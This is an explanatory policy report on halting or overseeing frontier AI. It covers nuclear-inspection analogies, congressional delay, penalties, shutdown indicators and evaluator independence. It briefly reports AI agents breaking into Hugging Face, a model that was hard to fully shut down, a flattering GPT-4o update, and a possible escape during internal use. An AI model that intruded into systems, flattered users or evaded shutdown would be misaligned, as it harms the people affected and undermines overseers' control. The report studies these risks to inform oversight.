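By Baker's rough estimate, inspecting the chips in large data centres would cost at most slightly more than governments already accept for nuclear inspections. His most useful advice is probably to start small. Every strong system he studied replaced a weaker one, and governments strengthened nuclear inspections most after Iraq exposed a gap in them. If an AI incident creates the political will for a halt, expanding a small existing inspectorate will be much easier than building one from a proposal.

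The perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems because it rests on few cases. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations in each category. If there were three, a system that missed half of all violations would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching them all. Only Iran is known to have pursued a weapon while under the Additional Protocol. The record also leaves out any secret programmes that nobody has found.

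*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the more basic objection that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements other experts can check against an objective standard, while AI has no equivalent that would reveal a harmful outcome in advance. Researchers who study the inner workings of models can't yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept.

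This is a strong objection to a treaty that bans dangerous models, since inspectors couldn't agree on which models those were. It matters less for a treaty that limits chips or training compute, which inspectors can count. The nuclear treaty works the same way, by tracking plutonium and uranium without judging a country's intentions.

The record since Baker wrote is also less encouraging. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired three years later. Inspections had worked well for decades, but they weren't enough to preserve the agreement once relations had collapsed.

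### Which cases does AI resemble?

**Frontier training looks most like nuclear material.** It needs scarce equipment from a handful of suppliers, and it takes place in buildings visible to satellites. These features made the nuclear treaty enforceable, and a halt on training could rely on them too.

Nuclear inspection becomes a weaker model for AI over time because the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, while the plutonium needed for a bomb has barely changed in decades. The IAEA can keep measuring the same thing, but inspecting AI would come to resemble searching for a biological weapons laboratory.

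**Finished models resemble germs more than nuclear weapons because they can be copied.** Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can stop an existing technology from spreading, because once the technology exists, others can copy the design and see the benefits. Khan's sales of centrifuge technology support this. Restraint would therefore have the best chance before a dangerous model exists, when the evidence of danger is also weakest.

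**Commercial stakes are much higher in AI than in most successful cases of restraint.** CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, but frontier models are nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Maas lists other features that helped past restraint but are weak or missing in AI. One is a long and uncertain path to a product with no profitable uses along the way, whereas AI companies can sell what they build at each step.

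He also mentions public aversion, which may have grown since he wrote in 2022, given that half of US adults in one poll wanted a pause. AI also has a partial substitute, because people could keep using existing models during a halt on training. That would satisfy many customers, but not a company or government that wants to get ahead of its rivals.

**Nuclear non-proliferation mostly restrained followers.** While most countries did not acquire nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union built up a combined arsenal of about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. A halt to frontier AI would have to restrain the leaders, which is closer to the aim of the Baruch Plan.

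Leaders have occasionally given up a whole class of weapon. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 medium-range and shorter-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. But both kept other nuclear missiles that could reach the same targets. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty.

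If the danger is loss of control, leaders' incentives may favor restraint more for AI than for nuclear weapons. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example with two countries in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, you have a reason to race too. If the rival holds back, racing would raise the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, so you would probably prefer to hold back too.

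In Carlsmith's example, each side wants to do what the other is doing, unlike in an ordinary arms race, where each side wants more weapons whatever the other does. A credible agreement could therefore last without much punishment for breaking it. The numbers in the example are invented, and the argument depends on both leaders believing something like them. Carlsmith acknowledges that a leader who thought the risk was close to zero would race anyway. Unlike the leaders in the example, those of the 1940s had no doubts about who controlled a nuclear bomb.

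**Accidents have often come before restraint.** Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash, and governments strengthened nuclear inspections after discovering Iraq's secret nuclear program. The break-in at Hugging Face prompted some restraint from the companies involved, but nobody died, and the resulting bills haven't passed. People can also draw the wrong lesson from an accident. AI Impacts points out that much of the public saw the Chernobyl disaster as a reason to abolish nuclear power, when it was a better reason to build safer reactors.

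A halt on AI might also have to work better than any of these restrictions did. AI Impacts notes that most past risks grew with the amount of technology in use, so two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one. A small amount of cheating on CFCs delays the ozone layer's recovery slightly, but if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, one successful violation might be enough. Violations can also go on for years, as illegal CFC-11 production did for about six before scientists reported it.

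## Why do governments delay?

The US Congress had been discussing AI safety for about three years when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Four months later, Congress still hadn't passed any of the bills that would let an official stop a frontier developer. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," Sen. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Political scientists and economists offer at least five explanations for this kind of delay. Each fits part of the record on AI, but not all of it.

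### Too early to know, then too late to change

David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to know what to change. By the time the harms are clear, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The early years of AI policy fit this well. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held forums to help senators understand AI. His working group's 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards, but it led mainly to more discussion. Later developments fit too, since Anthropic now has hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts that it mostly can't cancel.

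But some legislators still say it is too early to act. On September 16, 2026, Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to fast-track a bill requiring advanced models to have a kill switch controlled by their developers. Sen. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better first, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay. Because AI changes so quickly, there will probably always be something new to study, and Collingridge's early stage may never clearly end.

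Nor has wider use made AI harder to oppose. It has become less popular as it has spread.

### Concentrated gains and diffuse risks

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. In a large group, everyone can leave the work to someone else. A pause could cost a few AI companies and their investors billions of dollars, while its safety benefits would be spread over everyone.

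The companies have organised politically. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as in 2023. Campaign spending is much larger. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they act independently of candidates. It favours light national regulation and raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million.

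Public First, which supports stricter rules and is backed by Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million on the midterms, compared with at least $54 million from its opponent, Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The spending shows that AI companies don't all want the same thing. It doesn't refute Olson, though, because a few rich donors, some with a stake in a frontier company, supplied much of the money for stricter rules.

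It is hard to tell what effect the money had. In a New York primary in June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of the 41 were in safe seats. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The largest share of that 5% supported a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026).

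Win rates also don't measure the effect on legislators who kept quiet to avoid becoming a target. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, says Leading the Future wanted to intimidate legislators this way. The threat had probably weakened by September, when, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million.

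#### What voters want

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their choice, and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. That is a lot of concern for a supposedly diffuse risk, but the first question combined AI with data centres. HR NEWS attributes opposition to data centres more to electricity bills than to abstract fears about AI. Wiblin, who supports much stronger regulation, thinks AI was only the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash against Republicans.

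He also cites polling in which four in five Americans want safety rules even if the rules slow development. That figure closely matches a Gallup survey from spring 2025, which found 80% support overall and 79% among Republicans. Gallup asked about rules for "AI safety and data security", so some respondents may have been thinking mainly of privacy. The polls give lawmakers good reason to regulate AI, but they don't show that most voters want Congress to stop training runs.

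### Many places to block a bill

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that laws are harder to change when more people have to agree, especially if their views are far apart. An AI bill in Congress usually needs the support of at least one committee in each chamber, both full chambers and the president.

As many as eight House committees could have claimed the Great American AI Act because the 269-page draft covered so many subjects, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Hickenlooper wants a single select committee on AI to avoid such overlapping claims. But some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a similar panel to protect their jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and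 colleagues, 2026).

On September 29, one senator blocked a bill that would reportedly have made safety reviews of AI models mandatory. Sen. Mark Warner of Virginia and two other Democrats had introduced the bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. His office told Belmore (2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*) that Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

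After such an objection, the Senate can still debate the bill and vote on it in the ordinary way, but the majority leader largely controls the schedule, and Warner was in the minority. Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, was negotiating his own safety bill with Sen. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that those talks were at a standstill the same day and that Cruz said he was "frustrated" by the lack of agreement. He may therefore have objected to Warner's bill without opposing every safety law.

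Tsebelis's theory explains why Congress fails to pass bills that many of its members support, but it works less well elsewhere. The British government has a large majority and faces few obstacles in Parliament, yet it hasn't introduced the frontier AI bill it promised in 2024. The EU passed the AI Act that same year, even though it needed agreement between the European Parliament and the member governments.

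### Fear of falling behind a rival

Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how countries can end up in an arms race that none of them wants. When one country arms itself for protection, others feel less safe and arm themselves too. In AI, each government may worry that rivals would use its pause to catch up.

Officials in both Washington and Beijing have talked this way. In September, President Trump cited America's lead over China when he rejected a slowdown. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that, after Amodei's call to slow down, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused American organisations of "fearmongering" and China said it had no plans to slow development. But China's minister of state security warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party, so Beijing has its own reasons to want control over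 the technology.

American chip policy doesn't fit the explanation well. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. A government that was mainly afraid of China catching up would be unlikely to approve so many. Supporters argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology, and they may be right. But Nvidia had lobbied for the sales for months, so Olson's explanation probably fits better.

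### Dependence on developers for information

In 1982 the economists David Baron and Roger Myerson analysed how a government should regulate a monopoly when only the company knows its own costs. The company can gain by exaggerating its costs, so the government has to offer it better terms to get honest figures. AI regulators have a similar problem, because developers know the most about what their models can do and how a new rule would affect their companies.

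In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write that Schumer's nine AI forums in 2023 were closed to the press and public and gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators. They think this contributed to the failure of later bills, although Schumer blames Republicans for leaving negotiations. More recently, White reports, Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no power to require it.

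Lack of information explains only part of the delay. In September the heads of several leading developers publicly supported a slower pace. Trump replied that no industry's leaders had ever asked for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the claim that AI would take over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Suspicion is reasonable, because companies sometimes support rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. But a government that relies on developers for information and distrusts what they say needs its own way to verify it.

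Congressional committees can call witnesses and demand documents without the president's signature, and Democrats will chair them from January. Wiblin suggests asking OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to state under oath which models they are training and how much compute they are using. Legislators would also need staff who could tell whether the answers were complete.

### Can a shock end the delay?

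John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that big changes happen when three things come together: a problem people recognise, a solution someone has already worked out, and favourable politics. A crisis can bring them together, but usually only briefly.

For example, Senator Estes Kefauver's bill for stricter drug regulation was struggling in Congress when Americans learned in July 1962 that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad. Congress passed a stronger version of the bill, and President Kennedy signed it that October.

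The Hugging Face breach had a similar effect at first. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act followed within days of OpenAI's disclosure. The FRONTIER Act was already in draft, as Kefauver's bill had been. In September, Amodei's essay added to the pressure, as did the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone.

The Senate seemed close to acting too. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill might arrive the following week. Negotiators had a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation couldn't be rushed, and the House had only a week left before its election break. By September 16, the window to act before the election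 was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* notes that senators then left Washington without advancing a broad AI package.

In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and several possible solutions, but lacked the political support to act. The breach had no victims like those of thalidomide, and the president opposed binding rules. The breach had more effect on those who could act without Congress, such as the companies and California's attorney general.

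Wiblin thinks it would take another shock at least as big to change Trump's mind or win enough votes to override him. He expects that more legislators would then be involved, so they would know less about AI on average, and that voters might want to punish the companies. He therefore wants people to draft good legislation now. This seems sensible even for someone who doubts that another shock is coming, since a bill written during a few weeks of public anger is more likely to be bad.

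### The arithmetic of the new Congress

Democrats won the House and Senate on November 3. By December 1 they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and will hold the Senate 56 to 44, counting two independents who sit with them, according to Lau and colleagues. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
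|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

A bill can pass the House almost unanimously and still stall in the Senate. Most bills need only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but senators can use the filibuster to keep debating a bill indefinitely unless 60 of them vote to stop. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on the energy costs of data centres. It stalled in the Senate because only 57 senators voted to advance it, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Most Democrats opposed it because they thought it was too weak.

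Four Republican votes for an AI safety bill look achievable. Kennedy has written such a bill, Josh Hawley of Missouri has pushed for action, and Cruz says he hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". Democrats could also abolish the filibuster with a simple majority if they were united.

The veto is a much bigger obstacle. Overriding one would take the votes of 11 Senate Republicans, a quarter of the total, and 31 House Republicans, about 18%. The House number could fall to 28 if Democrats won all three undecided seats. Rep. Lori Trahan may advance a stricter FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. She could probably get it through the House, but Republican votes for an override would be harder to win.

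Congress could instead attach AI measures to a bill the president badly needs. It overrode only one veto in Trump's first term, on the annual defence bill. Legislators are trying to add chip export controls to this year's version, and leaders of both parties in the House support the idea. Wiblin suggests funding CAISI in a similar way, but neither the export controls nor the funding would let anyone stop an American training run.

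If Trump doesn't change his position and Congress can't override his veto, a law with that power would have to wait for the next president, who takes office on January 20, 2029.

### What a two-year delay means in numbers

If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during a delay of t months. The table shows this factor for two doubling times.

| Delay | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
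|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| One year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Two years | 11 times | 64 times |

These doubling times come from estimates of how quickly AI models are learning to do longer tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months.

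In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks that take at least 16 hours. Two more years of growth would raise that to about 170 hours (a little over four working weeks) at the slower rate, or 1,024 hours (about half a working year) at the faster rate. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the trend could slow or speed up.

Task length also doesn't measure danger. METR mostly tests software tasks that a computer can score. A model that does tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous, and it might even be safer if developers had become better at controlling it. A short task, such as stealing a password, can do a lot of harm.

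The calculation is more useful as a warning about how quickly a law can go out of date. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its enforcement powers over frontier models in August 2026. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows more than 500-fold in that time.

### The case for waiting

Rapid change is also an argument against legislating early. As training methods improve, a threshold based on training compute may soon cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Paul's example of doctors having to build kill switches into prescription software may be exaggerated, but it shows how a broad rule can cover products legislators didn't have in mind.

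Early rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the EU's main privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors, and the market for those vendors became 17% more concentrated. OpenAI and Google can afford audits and lawyers more easily than a start-up can. The FRONTIER Act is meant to address this by giving larger developers heavier duties.

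A bad rule can also last for decades, as the US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines did. A similar mistake in AI regulation could delay new medicines, and the people those medicines would have helped might never know.

#### When does waiting keep options open?

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that uncertainty is a reason to hold off on a project that can't be undone, such as flooding a valley for a dam. People often use similar reasoning to argue against regulating AI too soon. But developers keep working while a government waits, so the reasoning can support either waiting or regulating early.

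Waiting can lower the expected cost of a rule, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and legislators will find out in a year. A rule would cost society 10 units and, if the technology is dangerous, prevent a loss of 100. Passing it now costs 10. If the rule would still work next year, waiting reduces the expected cost to 2, because there is only a 20% chance that legislators will need it.

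Now suppose there is some chance, p, that next year will be too late. The expected cost of waiting becomes:

0.2 × [100p + 10(1 − p)] = 2 + 18p

Waiting still has the lower expected loss unless p is above about 44%. If the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 100, waiting is worse once p exceeds about 4%. So people who agree about the evidence can disagree about waiting because they expect different losses or disagree about whether a later rule would still work.

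The example assumes that no harm happens during the year and that legislators can't repeal the rule if the technology turns out to be safe. An expiry date would reduce the losses from acting early. The draft Great American AI Act set one for its override of state laws, which would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it.

Waiting makes most sense for rules that would work just as well later, such as a requirement to label AI-generated images. It is riskier when a rule could become useless before it is adopted, for instance because someone publishes a dangerous model's weights. Governments that want to wait before restricting training can keep more of their options by registering chips and hiring inspectors in the meantime.

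## What would show that oversight works, and what is visible now?

Outsiders can check whether a law says who may stop a training run, when officials heard about an incident, and whether anybody has practised a shutdown, even though they can't watch a company stop a run. They can check all ten indicators below in the same way, but each is much easier to imitate than to meet.

### Ten things an outsider can check

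1. **A named official with stopping power.** A law names the office that can order a frontier model's training, release or operation to stop because the model is dangerous. A task force that only coordinates agencies doesn't count, and neither does a company safety committee that executives can overrule. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group. It also says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives.
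2. **Orders that bind during an appeal.** The developer has to obey at once, unless a judge suspends the order. A firmly worded request can look similar until somebody refuses it.
3. **Notice before large training runs.** Officials learn the size and start date of a run early enough to object. A report that a developer publishes when it releases the model comes too late.
4. **Access to models and records.** Officials or evaluators can test unreleased models and read internal logs without the company's permission. The usual imitation is an audit without access, in which the auditor reads the company's policies but can't check whether staff followed them. The records also have to survive. According to Money.it's *L’AI Kill Switch Act è realtà*, the AI Kill Switch Act would make companies preserve their models and telemetry, the automatic record of what a system did.
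5. **Evaluators the developer neither chooses nor pays.** An evaluator that needs the developer's next contract may call itself independent, but it has a reason to be lenient.
6. **Rehearsed shutdowns.** An outsider watches the developer stop a running system, then checks that no copy is still working. A written plan isn't a rehearsal.
7. **A short, published time from incident to official notice.** Outsiders need the dates of the incident, its detection and the first report to a government. A 48-hour deadline means little if the clock starts only when the company decides that something counts as an incident.
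8. **Orders issued and obeyed.** There is a public order and independent confirmation that the system stopped. A company's announcement that it has paused its own work provides neither.
9. **Penalties that matter to the firm.** Defying an order costs more than obeying it. A fine can sound enormous and still fail this test.
10. **Rules for restarting.** The order says what the developer must show and who will check it. An expiry date alone lets the system restart whether or not anybody has fixed it.

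The sixth indicator is easy to overestimate. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can quickly return a released model to an earlier version worldwide, and that it did so in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. That ability is useful, but in July 2026 the company took ten days to find the last version of a model it was trying to shut down. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported that it held a full live emergency drill within the past year, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

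A fixed list like this can also encourage companies to do only what it requires. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes this objection to the AI Kill Switch Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He fears "a sort of false baseline of safety" that replaces competition between companies on safety. He may be right about rules that prescribe a particular safeguard. The objection is weaker against indicators such as access and reporting times, which mostly help outsiders notice when a safeguard has failed.

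### How the institutions score

The table shows the status of each indicator as of early December 2026. "Present" means the power or practice exists, even if nobody has used it. "Partial" means it is narrow, voluntary or meant for another purpose.

| Indicator | US federal | California | EU | UK | China | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named official | Partial: Commerce, through export controls | Absent: only proposed | Present: Commission, for the EU market | Partial: ministers, in emergencies | Partial: regulators, mainly over content | Partial: executives, without an outside check |
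| Orders bind during appeal | Present: the June order applied at once | Absent: only proposed | Present: going to court doesn't suspend a decision | Unknown: emergency powers never used | Present: lawsuits don't normally suspend orders | Absent: executives can reverse a stop |
| Notice before training | Absent: Biden's reporting order revoked | Absent: no such duty | Partial: notice may come mid-run | Absent: no such duty | Absent: filing covers public launches | Partial: Anthropic announced one start date |
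| Access | Partial: voluntary agreements | Partial: subpoenas, no right to test models | Present: can demand weights and code | Partial: voluntary | Partial: can test public services | Partial: by invitation |
| Independent evaluators | Partial: CAISI, if the developer agrees | Absent: only suggested | Partial: can appoint experts, none announced | Partial: AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | Partial: regulators, mainly on content | Absent: companies choose them |
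| Rehearsed shutdowns | Unknown: no public record | Absent: only proposed | Unknown: no public record | Unknown: no public record | Unknown: no public record | Partial: rollbacks and unverified drills |
| Time to official notice | Absent: no general duty | Partial: 15 days, narrow definition | Partial: officials learned of some cases from the press | Absent: no frontier duty | Partial: general cyber-incident rules | Unknown: most dates unpublished |
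| Orders obeyed | Present: Anthropic, June 2026 | Absent: lawsuit pending | Partial: under privacy law only | Absent: none known | Partial: suspensions over content | Partial: OpenAI's September stop was late |
| Penalties | Partial: export-control penalties | Absent: $1 million per violation | Partial: up to 3% of turnover | Absent: none for dangerous models | Partial: can close a service | Absent: none in the White House accord |
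| Restart rules | Absent: vague terms in June | Absent: only proposed | Absent: no clear test | Absent: no rules | Partial: some suspensions have fixed terms | Partial: each company judges itself |

No government has both a legal power written for dangerous models and a record of using it. The European Commission has such a power but no record of using it. The US government got a model withdrawn in June, but it did so under an export law.

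California could improve its column more with a single bill than any other government could. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), pointed out that the state's law has no provision for emergencies. If the legislature adopted all of the plan that Governor Newsom published in November, the state would gain a named official, binding orders, rehearsed shutdowns and at least a basic rule for ending an order.

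Anthropic has proposed a federal bill that would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. That would settle who is in charge, but the bill would apply only if at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, so it probably wouldn't have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

None of the ten indicators covers what happens if a shutdown fails. Because that might happen, Perez proposes two layers of law. The first would require developers to keep the ability to stop an agent at every point where it can be stopped, and would give officials emergency authority over the infrastructure it runs on. The second would provide safeguards for when the stop doesn't work, including fallbacks that don't depend on AI. A hospital or a power company might need these fallbacks regardless of who had authority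 over the model.

### Is $20 million a day a lot?

The AI Kill Switch Act's top penalty, for defying an emergency order, is $20 million a day. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. This figure is unaudited, and companies usually calculate recurring revenue by projecting a recent period over a whole year. Taken at face value, it comes to:

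$70 billion ÷ 365 = about $192 million a day

The penalty would be about 10% of OpenAI's daily revenue, or about 15% if the company's annual revenue were instead $50 billion.

Whether that is enough depends on what the company would lose by obeying. Suppose a model brings in a share s of daily revenue R, and the company keeps a fraction m of that revenue after paying to run the model. Obeying a shutdown order costs s × m × R a day, so paying the fine is cheaper when:

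s × m × R > $20 million

With R at $192 million and m at one half, a company would save money by defying the order if the model brought in more than about 21% of the company's revenue, which a flagship model could easily do. The calculation leaves out several deterrents (lawsuits, lost customers and the chance that a judge would jail executives for contempt) and one incentive to defy the order, the value of staying ahead of rivals.

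The table compares other penalties with the same revenue figure.

| Penalty | Amount | OpenAI's revenue over |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 7.5 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch Act, other violations | $2 million a day | 15 minutes |
| Proposed RAISE Act 2.0, 30 days of a repeat violation | $90 million | 11 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order for 30 days | $600 million | 3 days |
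| EU AI Act, maximum fine | $2.1 billion | 11 days |

RAISE Act 2.0 is a New York bill that would fine developers by the day, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. It would also require annual outside audits and quarterly reports on research done by AI. Its fines would be much heavier than under the state's existing law, but still small for OpenAI.

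The EU's maximum is the largest amount in the table. A company that defied an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would owe as much after 105 days, and a daily fine has the advantage that it keeps growing. The FRONTIER Act's prison terms may matter more than any of these amounts, because executives would have to serve them personally.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator?

The best evidence on whether this matters comes from pollution control. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that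 a factory met the standard, and the factories in the group cut their pollution.

The researchers made all of these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most. AI evaluations are also harder to recheck than emissions, because a second inspector can measure a chimney again, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Still, auditors in Gujarat had been misreporting something fairly easy to measure, and a vaguer standard would probably give a lenient evaluator more room to pass a model that should fail.

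Frontier developers mostly use the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which companies pay the people who check them. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI listed CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute and METR as evaluators with no financial ties to it. It said only that three others (Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio) had no governance ties to it. Google DeepMind said it pays its evaluators, but never on condition that they reach a particular conclusion. Even so, wanting to be hired again may influence an evaluator.

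Developers also control much of what evaluators can see and publish:

- **Access.** Google DeepMind gave its evaluators a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro without the relevant safety filters. OpenAI went further and offered a version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Neither company reported giving evaluators direct access to a model's weights.
- **Timing.** OpenAI said its external tests finished after it had already made the model widely available to its own staff. An evaluator would have been too late to prevent an escape during internal use.
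- **Publication.** OpenAI requires evaluators to get its approval before they publish results from the period before release. METR published a report on these terms and said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.
- **Telling the government.** OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside authority if a model exceeded its own limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind said it "aims" to share such information with governments where appropriate.

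The companies gave these answers in the spring, before the summer's break-ins, and may have changed their policies since.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer. The evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties or payments that depend on the result. Under OpenAI's approval rule, evaluators appear to lack full editorial control, even if the company uses the rule only to remove confidential details.

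Stricter rules have drawbacks too. Replacing evaluators regularly makes it harder for them to grow close to a company, but each new team has to learn the company's systems. A waiting period before evaluators can take a job at a developer might deter good candidates. Very few people have the right expertise, and many of them have worked for a frontier company, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues against excluding everyone with a past connection to one.

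California's plan deals better with who chooses the auditors than with who pays them. CalMatters reports that the state might assign auditors, but would also fund a public computing service with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors, which implies that companies would still pay. If the state decided who got the next job, an auditor would have much less reason to please the company, so it would matter less who paid. A common fund that all developers paid into, like the one in Gujarat, would be safer still.

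### What the published grades measure

The AI Safety Index is the best-known attempt to compare developers. Its July 2026 edition gave nobody better than a C+.

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
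| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades. The existential safety column covers how prepared a company is to control systems that match or exceed human abilities.

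The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached certain limits. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek received lower grades than in the previous edition, while Meta's grade improved. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

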